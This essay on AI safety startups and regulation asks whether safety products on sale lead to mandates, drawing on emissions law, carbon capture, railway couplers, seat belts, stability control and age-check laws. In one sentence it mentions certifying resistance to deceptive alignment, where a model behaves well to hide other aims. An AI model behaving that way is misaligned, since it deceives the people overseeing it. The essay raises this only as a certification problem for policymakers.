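# Do Purchasable Safety Products Lead Governments to Mandate Safety?

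## The argument and its premises

Safety regulation legally requires firms to protect people from the harm their products and workplaces can cause. Much of it works through mandates, which require firms to use a safety measure or reach a level of safety. US law, for instance, requires seat belts in new cars and child-resistant containers for most prescription pills. In some cases the safety product was on sale years before the mandate, while in others the mandate came first and gave industry a deadline to develop something that met it.

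Companies have begun to sell tools for testing, monitoring and restricting AI systems, and some people in AI safety (the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI) hope that these sales will make regulation easier. *AI Safety Needs Startups*, by Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes (2026), expresses this hope: "If companies can purchase safety, then governments can mandate safety." The essay appeared in March on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Landes works there, and Mawby is building an AI safety company.

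Mawby and Landes add the condition that the technology "must be something you can buy". At best, only the few people who understand a safety technique in a research paper can use it. Once it becomes a product, an executive who could never judge the research can still judge whether to buy it. Mawby and Landes don't explain why the same should hold for a government, but the reason is easy to infer. A product has a price, so officials can estimate what a requirement would cost, and it has a supplier, so a firm with no safety researchers can still comply.

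The essay mainly tries to persuade people to found or join companies that sell AI safety, from paid attempts to break a system to safety-linked insurance. It gives only a few lines to the claim that such products lead governments to mandate safety, but its argument depends on that claim more than that brief treatment suggests. Mawby and Landes concede at the start that markets are "terrible at pricing safety" and that companies cut corners when nobody regulates them. If so, many firms will not buy a safety product just because it is available, and a mandate is the obvious way to make them.

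One can accept the business case without this step, roughly as Geoff Ralston does in *How profits can drive AI safety*. Ralston runs a fund that invests in safety startups, and compares them to cybersecurity firms, whose $300 billion industry lets the internet economy work. Ralston does not claim that the startups will lead to mandates, and doubts that profit will deal with some of the gravest dangers, such as AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended.

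### Possible or likely?

The word "can" has two possible readings. On the weak reading, having a product on the market makes it possible for a government to require it. On the strong reading, it makes a mandate likely. Taken literally, the sentence supports only the weak reading. But that gives a founder little reason to expect a law, because governments never do many of the things they are able to do.

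If a safety product sold for decades and no government ever required it, that would count against the strong reading but not the weak one. A mandate that came before any product would count against the added condition that the technology must first be for sale. It would not contradict the quoted sentence, which is only about what happens once firms can buy safety.

The full route from a product on sale to a safer industry needs four premises:

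1. Firms can buy a product that reduces the risk in question.
2. The product's availability removes a legal or practical obstacle to a mandate.
3. Someone then presses for a mandate, and the government acts.
4. The government sets the mandate at the level of safety that the product makes possible.

The weak reading needs only the premises that the product exists and that it removes the obstacle. The strong reading also needs the political step. Neither needs the premise about the level, but without it the mandate may do very little good. For example, a government could require AI companies to monitor their systems and then count whatever they were already doing as monitoring.

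The obstacle in the second premise can be a legal objection that a product on sale would remove. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emissions-control devices on cars sold in the county. *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (National Research Council, 2006) reports that the county's legal counsel answered that any such rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was "perfected and available on the market".

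Other laws require less. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can require child-resistant packaging for a household substance if it makes certain findings, one of which, according to the CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, is that the technology "exists or can be developed". The packaging does not have to be on sale already, though the finding may be easier to defend if it is.

### Kinds of mandate

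A technology-following standard is one that a government imposes only after someone has shown that a product can meet it. The home smoke alarm is a familiar case. The engineer Duane Pearsall developed a battery-powered detector for homes in 1969, and FireRescue1 reports that building codes had begun to require detectors in new homes by the mid-1970s.

A fair amount of work came between the product and the mandate. According to NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, its staff tested and improved prototypes with the industry and the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories, and the first standard for smoke alarms came out in 1974. NIST also sponsored experiments in which researchers lit fires in houses due for demolition to learn how many detectors a home needs and where they should go. So besides the product itself, the people who wrote the codes had a way to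 tell a good detector from a bad one and instructions for installing it.

In 1976 the National Fire Protection Association's Life Safety Code "required" alarms in all US homes, but IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame* notes that this was technically a recommendation. The association is a private body, and its codes become mandatory only when a government adopts them.

A technology-forcing standard sets a requirement that existing commercial products cannot meet and a deadline for firms to develop products that can. Under the National Research Council's definition, the technology should also have already proved feasible in an experiment or pilot, so the regulator has some evidence that it can work. House paint is one example. Solvents in paint evaporate as it dries and help to form smog. In 1999 the air quality district for the Los Angeles area set tighter solvent limits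 for 11 categories of coatings, with the final limits due in July 2006. Manufacturers had said that a new coating takes about five to seven years to develop when the resin technology for it is not yet available, and the district allowed seven.

The paint industry sued and won on procedural grounds, and the district largely readopted the limits in 2002. In *American Coatings v. South Coast Air etc. Dist* (2012), the Supreme Court of California held that the district could rely on technology that did not yet exist if it could reasonably expect that technology by the deadline. Many coatings already met the final limits, though, so the rule forced new technology in only part of the market.

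The same requirement can also force the development of new technology in one place and follow existing technology in another. The National Research Council contrasts US practice on vehicle emissions with Europe's, where governments required new control technologies only after those technologies had succeeded in the American market.

Those two terms describe timing, but mandates also differ in form. A performance standard sets a required result without saying how to achieve it, while a design standard requires a particular device or method. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, by Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, gives examples from car regulation. A limit on emissions is a performance standard, and a rule that every car carry a specific type of catalytic converter is a design standard.

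Child-resistant caps must meet a performance standard. At least 85% of the children in the test must fail to open the package within five minutes, and at least 90% of the adults must succeed. The federal regulation, reproduced in the eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, requires a tester to sit down with two children aged about three and a half to four, hand them identical packages and ask them to try to open them. The tester may not call it a game or offer a reward. The regulation also bars the Commission from prescribing specific packaging designs, so manufacturers may use any cap that passes the test.

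The US workplace rule on exit signs, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, sets a design standard for the lettering. The word "Exit" must be in letters at least six inches high, with main strokes at least three-quarters of an inch wide. The same rule sets a performance standard for the lighting, since it requires only a minimum brightness and "a reliable light source". Real rules mix the two types of standard, and the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese complains in a presentation that the labels are used inconsistently enough to get in the way of evaluating rules at all.

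The form of a mandate affects how much it depends on an existing product. A design standard prescribes a device, so somebody must at least have designed one. A performance standard can require more than the best product delivers, or much less.

Two more terms help describe that gap. Safety capacity is the level of safety that the best available product or method could deliver, whether or not firms use it. Existing practice is what firms in an industry already do. Smoke alarms illustrate these terms too, with households in place of firms. The best alarm on sale is the capacity, and what the average home has installed is the practice. According to *Smoke Alarm History*, an estimated 50% of US homes reported having working alarms in 1980, about a decade after Pearsall's detector, and 75% did by 1984. The gap also reopens whenever the product improves. Updated US standards with new tests for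 smoke alarms took effect on June 30, 2024, and NIST expects the newer devices to replace the old ones only "over time".

The fourth premise assumes that whoever writes the mandate looks at capacity. They may look at practice instead, and sometimes the law requires them to. When the Commission sets a packaging standard, for example, it must consider the manufacturing practices of the industries affected, among other things. This is reasonable, since a regulator who ignored how factories work could easily demand the impossible. But it means a better product on sale need not raise the requirement by as much as it could.

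### Precedents without mandates

Mawby and Landes offer historical precedents. Volvo developed the three-point seat belt and gave away the patent. WhatsApp built mature encryption research into a messaging app with billions of users. Levi-Strauss audited its supply chain and insisted on minimum standards for workers, even where mistreating them was legal. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's security infrastructure, protects small and sensitive websites for free.

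These examples are all meant to show companies that shipped safety "without first waiting around for permission", when no government had required it. According to the essay, Levi-Strauss did what governments couldn't or wouldn't do. Apple also makes the list for storing face and fingerprint data in a separate chip, a decision that Mawby and Landes say led to clashes with the US government. Those clashes make Apple an awkward precedent for the idea that governments will adopt what companies have built.

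Hardly any of the examples involve buying safety from a supplier. Volvo and Cloudflare gave something away, and WhatsApp and Apple changed their own products. Levi-Strauss probably comes closest to a mandate, because its suppliers had to meet the standards or lose its business. But Levi-Strauss imposed those standards as a large customer and was free to drop them.

Volvo's seat belt is the only example on the list that was followed by a well-known mandate. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) notes that Volvo began fitting the belt as standard in 1959 and that a federal seat belt requirement for new cars followed nine years later. This order of events fits the argument but doesn't show that the product influenced lawmakers. Mawby and Landes don't use the example to show that either. They cite Volvo for the free patent and the estimated one million lives saved.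 Their examples support a different claim, that a company with enough market power can spread a safety measure without any law, and mandates become less necessary the more often this happens.

### Rewards now, rules later

Arbel also wants to build safety first and regulate later, but would have the government pay for the work. Arbel proposes a set of rewards called "catalytic regulation": tax credits for safety research, a tax credit for customers who choose certified AI services, an advantage in federal procurement, and a presidential medal. The model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax incentive to work on rare diseases and preceded hundreds of approvals. Like the leading AI developers, those companies were not short of money, but Arbel argues that a credit can still change which projects a company assigns its next engineers to.

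Arbel connects the rewards to later mandates in two ways. First, Arbel thinks that nobody yet knows enough about making AI safe to write good requirements ("We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI"), and that rewards would produce practices and tests that a future law could draw on. Second, practices that become established could define "reasonable care", the standard courts use in negligence cases to judge whether someone was careful enough, and regulators could point to that standard when they act.

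This argument is more cautious than the one from startups. Mawby and Landes write that the research exists but lacks people to build companies around it. Arbel thinks much of the knowledge is missing too, which puts the first premise in doubt, at least for now. Arbel saw little interest in mandates in Washington in April 2026 and presents the rewards as preparation in case that changes, which amounts to the weak reading. Mawby and Landes also leave open the question of who will buy safety if markets price it badly. Arbel's answer is to have taxpayers cover part of the bill.

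The government would have difficulty knowing what it was paying for. The credit for customers depends on a certificate, which Arbel wants to cover properties such as resistance to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in order to hide other aims. If officials could reliably certify that, they would already have much of what a mandate needs. Otherwise they might end up subsidising the wrong products. Arbel admits that a full set of criteria may not exist yet, and would start with "common sense" requirements and update them once or twice a year. *Racing to Safety*, the companion article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, faces the same problem because it also proposes taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers, and someone would have to decide which developers are unsafe.

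Under negligence law, courts treat an industry's customary practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive evidence. Rewards that got most AI developers to adopt a better practice would therefore tend to raise the legal standard too. A better product that few developers bought would raise it much less.

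## When a safety measure counts as available

The 1950s legal opinion on exhaust devices held that Los Angeles County could require a device only if it was both "perfected" and "available on the market". A working prototype would have met neither condition. The National Research Council describes this as the accepted view in Los Angeles at the time. It favored car manufacturers, because they were best placed to perfect a device and the county could not require one until somebody did.

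US law mostly no longer works like this, which counts against Mawby and Landes's claim that a government can require safety only once firms can buy it. Several of the main safety statutes let an agency act on much less than a product for sale, and an agency can also decide that a product for sale isn't enough.

A safety measure typically goes through these stages on the way to general use:

1. Someone has invented it.
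2. A trial has shown that it works.
3. One supplier sells it.
4. Several suppliers sell it.
5. Firms across the industry can afford it, and suppliers can make enough of it.
6. Most firms already use it.

Few people would call a bare invention available, but people use the word for all five later stages. The claim that governments can mandate what companies can purchase is about the moment when one supplier starts to sell. If the law requires only a successful trial, a government can act before there is anything to buy, and the first sale removes no legal obstacle. If the law requires that the whole industry be able to afford the measure, the first sale is far from enough. If there is only one supplier, a mandate would also force everyone to buy from it, and it could raise its price. If a government waits until most firms use a measure, its mandate binds only the firms that have not yet adopted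 it.

### What the statutes require

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act covers pollution from new factories and power plants, and in some cases from existing ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must identify the "best system of emission reduction" that "has been adequately demonstrated", taking into account cost, energy needs and other environmental effects. It then sets an emissions limit based on the cuts that system can achieve. This is a performance standard because plants may meet the limit another way, but the limit still depends on a particular technology.

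The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these rules, has read "has been adequately demonstrated" loosely since 1973, although the phrase sounds as if it requires a track record. EPA (2025) proposes repealing limits on power plants, and the Sabin Center's *EPA's Proposed Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards* (2025), a comment from Columbia Law School, opposes the repeal. The two documents cite largely the same cases but draw opposite conclusions.

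In *Essex Chemical v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the court described a demonstrated system as one that is reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient and not "exorbitantly costly". It cannot be "purely theoretical or experimental", but the industry need not be using it routinely. *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) lets EPA consider the time firms have before a rule applies, though it may not rely on a "crystal ball". *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) allows a limit stricter than operating plants have met over the long term, if EPA has substantial evidence that the necessary improvements are feasible. In *Lignite Energy Council v. EPA* (1999), the court let the agency extrapolate from one industry to another, in that case from utility boilers to industrial ones.

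Under these cases, a system can count as available even if nobody sells it to the industry in question or uses it there routinely. A good trial can be enough if EPA can explain how firms will get from the trial to compliance by the deadline.

Other clean air laws refer more explicitly to future technology. Federal limits for nonroad engines, such as those in tractors, are based on technology that EPA determines "will be available", and the law on fuel vapour from vehicles refers to means "reasonably expected to be available for production". The law in the paint case used the phrase "best available retrofit control technology", yet it let the air district rely on future coatings.

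The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible" when it limits exposure to a toxic substance. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court took "feasible" to mean "capable of being done" and held that OSHA need not weigh the costs of such a limit against its benefits. OSHA must still show that the limit is technologically and economically feasible.

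The D.C. Circuit set a lenient standard for technology in *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a challenge to OSHA's limit on lead in workplace air. OSHA had to show that someone had at least conceived of devices or methods likely to meet the limit, and that the industry could generally adopt them. This test comes closer than any of the others to accepting an invention alone. The Second Circuit had been similarly permissive in 1975, when it upheld a limit on vinyl chloride that manufacturers said they could not meet. But OSHA still needed evidence about each industry, and in the lead case the D.C. Circuit sent the limit back for many industries where the evidence was too weak.

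A limit is economically feasible if the industry as a whole can survive it, even if some firms close. The controls don't have to be on sale, though a quoted price makes it easier to show that the industry can bear the cost.

Under the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, the CPSC must find that child-resistant packaging is "technically feasible, practicable, and appropriate" for the substance. Packaging that hasn't been developed yet can meet the first requirement. Packaging is practicable if manufacturers can adapt it to mass production, so a cap that no filling line can handle would fail. It is appropriate if it protects the contents and doesn't interfere with their storage or use. The test with children applies to any design, so the maker of a new cap can prove that it works without selling any.

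Under the Act, a packaging rule normally has to take effect within a year of the Commission issuing it, far less time than the Los Angeles paint manufacturers had. That leaves little time to develop a new closure, test it on children and adults, and refit the filling lines. So although the Act lets the Commission rely on packaging that is only foreseeable, the Commission has good reason to start with substances for which somebody already makes a suitable package.

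The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires federal car safety standards to be "practicable." In the early 1970s, Chrysler and other manufacturers challenged a standard for automatic restraints, such as airbags, which protect people in a crash without any action on their part. They argued in part that the government could not require technology that was still under development. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit held that the government could require it. But the court delayed the standard because the government had specified the crash-test dummy so loosely that different laboratories could get different results from the same car.

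A device can also be on sale, and even in use, without being practicable. Truck manufacturers fitted antilock brakes in the 1970s to meet a federal braking standard, and many of the devices malfunctioned on the road. In *Paccar v. NHTSA* (1978), the Ninth Circuit found that the standard had not been practicable when it took effect and suspended the parts of the standard that had led manufacturers to fit the devices.

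### Carbon capture at power plants

The hardest recent case comes from section 111. A power plant with carbon capture sends its exhaust through a scrubber, where a chemical solvent absorbs the carbon dioxide. Steam then heats the solvent to release the gas, which the operator compresses and sends, usually by pipeline, to underground storage. In April 2024 EPA decided that a system capturing 90% of the carbon dioxide was adequately demonstrated, and based limits on it for coal plants that would still be running in 2039 and for new gas plants built to run most of the time. EPA's *BSER At-A-Glance* (2024) gives January 1, 2032 as the coal plants' compliance deadline.

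EPA could easily have shown that carbon capture equipment was for sale, but it had to show more than that. The Sabin Center lists capture systems from Fluor, Mitsubishi, Shell and a partnership of BASF and Linde, and says that reputable vendors offer commercial guarantees. It also counts 34 commercial-scale projects worldwide that were capturing and storing carbon dioxide in 2023, but only four were at power plants. The largest group processed natural gas, and others made ethanol, fertiliser or hydrogen. EPA (2024) relied on this experience in other industries, and on tests, engineering studies and improvements to the technology since the first large power plant projects.

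Much of the dispute concerned two of those projects, both at coal plants. Boundary Dam, in Saskatchewan, Canada, captured 89.7% of its carbon dioxide in a three-day test soon after its system started up in 2014. According to EPA's 2025 proposal, it captured no more than 63% in any calendar year between 2015 and 2022. The operator sent at most about three-quarters of the exhaust through the system, which was often out of service. After improvements around 2024, the plant captured 83%, counting only the hours when the system was running.

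The Petra Nova carbon capture system in Texas captured 92.4% of the carbon dioxide in the exhaust it treated over three years. But it treated only part of the exhaust from one generating unit, so at full load it captured about 36% of that unit's emissions. It did not capture carbon dioxide from the separate gas turbine that supplied its steam and electricity. The owners shut the system down in 2020 because selling the carbon dioxide to oil producers, who inject it to push out more oil, was no longer profitable. It restarted in 2023.

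The Sabin Center replies that operators chose to capture less. They built systems to match the carbon dioxide they had contracted to sell, and without a legal requirement they had no reason to capture more. To treat a plant's whole exhaust, a firm would need larger or additional scrubbers of the same kind. If this is right, EPA's 2025 proposal treats how much plants have captured as if it were how much they could capture. The Sabin Center also objects to requiring a system to capture 90% over a full calendar year before EPA can call it demonstrated. EPA could then never require new equipment unless firms had first run it voluntarily for a year, which would recreate much of Los Angeles County's problem.

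That answer works well for Petra Nova but less well for Boundary Dam. EPA quotes Boundary Dam's operator as saying that one reason it treated only some of the exhaust was to "maintain long-term reliable operation", which is a technical reason. When the operator later treated more of the exhaust, the system captured 87% of the carbon dioxide in it, down from 90%. On this evidence, the equipment can capture 90% in a test and can probably come close for long periods. There is much less evidence that an ordinary coal plant could capture 90% all year. Under *Sierra Club v. Costle*, EPA might still be able to set a standard despite that gap, but it would have to show how plants could close it.

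Cost was also a problem, because EPA's 2025 estimate for carbon capture was $53.70 per megawatt-hour, and the most it had previously accepted as reasonable, based on scrubbers for sulphur dioxide, was $18.50. The estimate used more pessimistic assumptions about running time, capture rates and tax credits than EPA had used in 2024. EPA had then assumed that plants with carbon capture would generate 80% of the electricity they could produce at full power all year, while the average US coal plant generated 42% in 2023.

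The two sides also disagreed about pipelines and storage. The US has about 5,000 miles of carbon dioxide pipelines, mostly far from coal plants. The Sabin Center points out that about 80% of emitting facilities are within 62 miles of a potential storage site, so short new pipelines would be enough. EPA answers that it takes time to find out whether a potential site is suitable, and that the nearest one may not be.

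EPA's 2025 proposal also changed its reading of the law. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review these standards at least every eight years, and EPA inferred that a technology needing that long to develop cannot count as demonstrated. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce went further, arguing that EPA had no authority to project which technologies might emerge as demonstrated. The 2032 deadline was less than eight years away when EPA issued the rule, so even under EPA's new reading, whether the technology counts as demonstrated depends largely on why plants needed that time. The Sabin Center says the technology was ready and plants needed the years for permits, contracts and construction.

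On September 14, 2026, EPA signed a partial repeal that removed the limits based on 90% carbon capture. EPA (2026) explains that the limits relied on technology "not available at the scale and pace required". Several suppliers were selling capture systems, so "available" here means something close to affordable and deliverable across the industry. *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026) reports that the association of investor-owned utilities, whose members would have had to buy the equipment, supported repealing the carbon capture standards.

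Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit on September 17, and a coalition of states and cities followed on October 1. The repeal was due to take effect on November 16. The court had not ruled on the merits by November 3, when Jones (2026) described the case in *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*.

EPA's position in court is awkward because an older standard for new coal plants, based on capturing part of their carbon dioxide, remains in force while EPA works on repealing it too. Before the final decision, E&E News' *EPA’s power plant repeal could leave some rules in place* pointed out that EPA might have to argue against carbon capture as a basis for standards while still having a standard based on it. EPA proposes to repeal the remaining standards on the different ground that Congress never gave it authority under section 111 to regulate power plants'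 emissions because of climate change. If the courts accept that argument, EPA will lack this authority no matter how well carbon capture works or who sells it.

### How much a sale matters in law

None of these four statutes requires a product to be on sale before the government can impose a mandate. Los Angeles County's lawyers did require this, and California's device law of the 1960s tied its mandate to devices the state had certified, but such rules are the exception. The second premise is therefore too strong as a general claim about the law, because the law often doesn't impose the obstacle that a sale is supposed to remove.

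A product on sale still helps a good deal, because each of these tests involves some judgement about whether firms can comply in time and at a cost they can afford. An agency with a supplier's price, delivery times and guarantees can judge this much better than one with a research paper. Carbon capture already had suppliers and guarantees, but no power plant had captured 90% of its carbon dioxide for a whole year. One such plant would probably have helped the 2024 rule more than several additional vendors.

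These statutes also leave the agency a lot of discretion over what counts as enough evidence. EPA found 90% capture adequately demonstrated in April 2024 and rejected it in September 2026. The suppliers and the leading plants were largely the same on both dates, but a new administration had taken office in between.

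## Mandates that followed products already on sale

A government may wait until a safety product is on sale before mandating it, even if it could act sooner. This is roughly what happened in the US with railway air brakes, automatic couplers, seat belts and electronic stability control, which firms had all been selling for years before a federal mandate. Mawby and Landes mention only the seat belt, but all four cases fit their argument about as well as any in the history of safety regulation. Online age checks, a more recent case, fit it less well.

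### Railway brakes and couplers

On most American freight trains of the 1880s, workers joined cars by going between them as they met, guiding an iron link into place and dropping in a pin. To slow the train, they walked along the roofs and turned a hand brake on each car. *The Interstate Commerce Commission*, an 1893 magazine article by the union leader Debs, quotes that federal railway regulator's casualty figures for the year to June 1891. Coupling or uncoupling cars killed 415 employees and injured 9,431, and falls from trains and engines killed another 598.

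Products that made both jobs safer had long existed. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869 that let the engineer slow the cars from the locomotive. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* reports that 7,224 American cars had Westinghouse's automatic version by 1880. In 1873, Eli Janney patented a coupler that locked by itself when two cars met and that a worker could open with a lever at the side.

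Railways fitted automatic couplers and air brakes to passenger trains long before most freight trains had them. Hutchinson's blog history *A Dangerous Ride* (2012) estimates that 95% of passenger cars had automatic couplers in 1889, but only 6% of freight cars did. One reason was that accidents cost railways little. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* cites surveys from about 1900 in which only about half of fatal work accidents led to any compensation, which averaged about half a year's pay. The air brake also didn't suit long freight trains until Westinghouse modified it in about 1887. And railways constantly exchanged freight cars, so a company that bought new couplers gained little while other companies' cars still used links and pins.

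Some states passed their own laws to solve the problem. McChord (1913), a member of the commission, argues in his speech *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* that these laws made matters worse because they led railways to adopt different types of coupler in different states. Meanwhile, the Master Car Builders' Association, an industry body, had begun to promote Janney's design after trials in 1886 and 1887.

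In 1889 the commission began campaigning for a federal law and publishing national accident statistics. A House committee report, which the U.S. Supreme Court later cited, attributed 38% of railway employees' deaths and 46% of their injuries in 1889 and 1890 to coupling cars or setting brakes. According to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), railways had generally opposed safety laws because of the cost, but by 1891 almost everyone involved agreed that something had to be done. Conflicting state laws had given the railways their own reason to want a federal law.

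The Safety Appliance Act of March 2, 1893 required every car in interstate traffic to have automatic couplers, and every train to have enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed. By McChord's count, about 300,000 of the country's 1.3 million locomotives and cars (23%) had automatic couplers by then. Air brakes were common on some lines. The Northern Pacific had them on 75% to 80% of its freight cars by 1891, according to notes to a railway history on Stanford University's website.

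The Act set a deadline of January 1, 1898, which the commission extended until August 1900. Coupling accidents killed 433 employees and injured 11,277 in 1893. In 1911, when all locomotives and cars had automatic couplers, these accidents killed 209 and injured 2,966, although the railways had nearly twice as many vehicles. Casualties per million vehicles fell by more than 85%. The law did not cause all of this decline, since railways had begun installing the couplers in about 1888 and would presumably have installed more without it.

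The brake requirement worked less well at first, because the law required power brakes only on a "sufficient" number of cars, which nobody could enforce. In 1903 Congress set a minimum of 50% of the cars in a train, and the commission had raised it to 85% by 1910.

### Seat belts

Doctors were asking for seat belts in cars before most American carmakers sold them. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a 1953 call by Colorado's medical society for belts in all cars. In 1955 Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and General Motors offered them as options. Ford built its 1956 advertising around safety, and buyers wanted far more belts than it had planned for. But Chevrolet outsold Ford, and many in the industry concluded that "safety does not sell". Volvo began installing shoulder belts in 1959.

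The first attempts at a federal mandate failed. Congressman Kenneth Roberts held hearings in 1958 on requiring seat belts, which had been on sale for three years, but found little support. A New York law had more effect, leading the major manufacturers to announce in 1961 that all their 1962 models would have anchor points for lap belts. They later made front lap belts standard from January 1964.

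Congress regulated the quality of seat belts before the federal government required them in ordinary cars. Rothberg (1976), in *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program*, attributes a 1963 law on minimum standards for belts to fears that growing demand would bring badly made ones onto the market. A 1964 law directed the government to specify safety equipment for the cars it bought.

US road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. At Senator Abraham Ribicoff's nationally televised hearings in 1965, General Motors' leaders struggled to say how much the company spent on safety. Late that year the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the industry's designs. General Motors' president later apologised before Ribicoff's subcommittee after it emerged that the company had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. Both houses of Congress passed the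 National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966.

The Act gave the new federal car safety agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), until January 31, 1967 to issue its first standards, and required it to base them on existing ones, which in practice were mostly the government's specifications for its own cars. From January 1968, the seat belt standard required new cars to have lap and shoulder belts at the outer front seats and lap belts at all other seats. Nader complained that the first set of standards merely reflected what the manufacturers wanted. William Haddon, who ran the agency, replied that they went as far as existing information allowed.

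Nader had a point about front lap belts, which manufacturers had made standard three years earlier, but few American cars had shoulder belts. In August 1967 General Motors showed the agency crash-test films in which unbelted people in the back flew forward and hit the heads of people wearing shoulder belts in front. Haddon asked for data, and the agency kept the shoulder belt requirement after Volvo produced a study of 28,000 Swedish crashes. In that study, nobody wearing Volvo's belts had died in a crash below 60 miles per hour, while people without them had died at speeds as low as 12.

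The belt mandate didn't make people wear belts. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, cite figures showing that 77% to 80% of vehicles had belts by 1970 but only 25% to 30% of motorists used them. From August 1973 an NHTSA standard called for an interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Many drivers hated it, and Congress repealed the requirement in 1974. So even a device that is already on sale and works as intended can lose its mandate if the public won't accept it.

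### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) detects when a car starts to skid and brakes individual wheels to bring it back on course. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz introduced it in 1995. In the US, ESC was on 10% of 2003 models and 29% of 2006 models, according to NHTSA (2007).

NHTSA had been looking for ways to reduce rollover crashes since the early 1990s. Rollovers killed more than 10,000 of the 33,000 vehicle occupants who died in crashes in 2004. In 2001 the agency started to rate new cars on rollover resistance, and manufacturers responded with wider and more stable SUVs. But these design changes could reduce the risk only to a limited extent while customers wanted tall vehicles. In 2005 Congress ordered NHTSA to set a standard on rollovers "consistent with stability enhancing technologies" by April 2009.

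NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) met that order two years early. The rule phased ESC in from September 2008 and required it on nearly all new light vehicles from September 2011. The agency estimated from crash data that ESC reduced single-vehicle crashes by 34% for cars and 59% for SUVs, and prevented 71% of car rollovers and 84% of SUV rollovers in such crashes. It also estimated that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. ESC cost about $111 per vehicle, plus $368 for antilock brakes if the vehicle lacked them. NHTSA later estimated that ESC cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by 55% for cars and 50% for light trucks and vans.

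NHTSA attributed most of the expected benefit of ESC to manufacturers' existing plans rather than to the mandate. Manufacturers had told the agency that they planned to put ESC in 71% of their 2011 models, so it credited the rule with only 1,547 to 2,534 of the lives ESC was expected to save each year. This may understate the effect of regulation, because the manufacturers submitted those plans in the summer of 2006, a year after Congress had ordered a standard, and some of them were probably preparing for it.

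NHTSA set the requirement for electronic stability control at "the capabilities of current production systems", partly to ensure it was feasible. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, objected in *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* (2007) that every system on the road already did more than the rule required. She also thought the agency had overstated the benefits, because it had calculated them from those better systems. One complaint was that the rule had no test for understeer, when a car turns less sharply than the driver intends. NHTSA explained in the rule that it had no practical test yet, and that manufacturers were very unlikely to weaken systems that already had the necessary parts. On either view, the mandate spread existing technology to the remaining vehicles and did little to improve it.

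### Online age checks

Age checks were also sold as a product before they were generally required. British gambling sites were checking customers' ages against commercial databases by the late 2000s. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 then required commercial pornography sites to verify that their British visitors were adults. Several companies built products for the new market, including AgeID, which belonged to the owner of Pornhub.

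The government never brought the requirement into force. It postponed it several times, the last in June 2019, after officials failed to notify the European Commission of the details as EU law required. Privacy campaigners warned that the checks could create records of who watched what. In October 2019 the government dropped the scheme and said it would pursue the same aim through a broader law on online harm. That law, the Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, and pornography sites had to start checking ages in July 2025. Companies were ready to sell age checks in 2019, so a lack of products can't explain the six-year delay.

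In August 2023 the Australian government declined to require age checks for pornography because it considered the technology immature. In May 2024 it announced funding for a trial that could show whether this was still true. In November 2024, before the trial had produced an answer, Parliament passed a law requiring social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million.

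The trial's final report came out around the start of September 2025, nine months after the vote and three months before the law took effect on December 10. It concluded that age checks could be private and effective, but that no single method suited every service and that facial age estimates were less reliable near the age limit.

Between the refusal in 2023 and the law in 2024, the politics changed much more than the products. Parents and newspapers campaigned for an age limit, state premiers took up the idea, and Jonathan Haidt's bestseller *The Anxious Generation* blamed social media for harming children's mental health. Having products on sale probably made the law easier to defend, but the trial's findings can't have persuaded Parliament, which passed the law before the trial had produced any.

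### How long the products waited

The table shows the years from a product's introduction to the law or rule that required it, and then to the date the requirement fully applied. For the brake and coupler, the date of introduction is the patent date.

| Measure | Introduced | Share using it at the mandate | Mandate and level | What came before | Years to mandate / full force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
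| Air brake | 1869 | 75–80% of one large railway's freight cars | 1893: enough braked cars to control the train | Federal accident statistics, from 1889 | 24 / 31 |
| Automatic coupler | 1873 | 23% of locomotives and cars | 1893: all cars in interstate traffic | The same statistics | 20 / 27 |
| Lap belt | 1955, as a factory option | Nearly all new cars, in front | 1967: every seat | Rising deaths, Nader scandal | 12 / 13 |
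| Shoulder belt | 1959 | Few cars | 1967: outer front seats | The same | 8 / 9 |
| ESC | 1995 | 29% of 2006 models | 2007: level of current systems | 2005 law on rollovers | 12 / 16 |
| Age checks, UK pornography sites | By the late 2000s | No reliable figure | 2017: verify that visitors are adults | Concern about children's access | About 10 / 18, under a later law |
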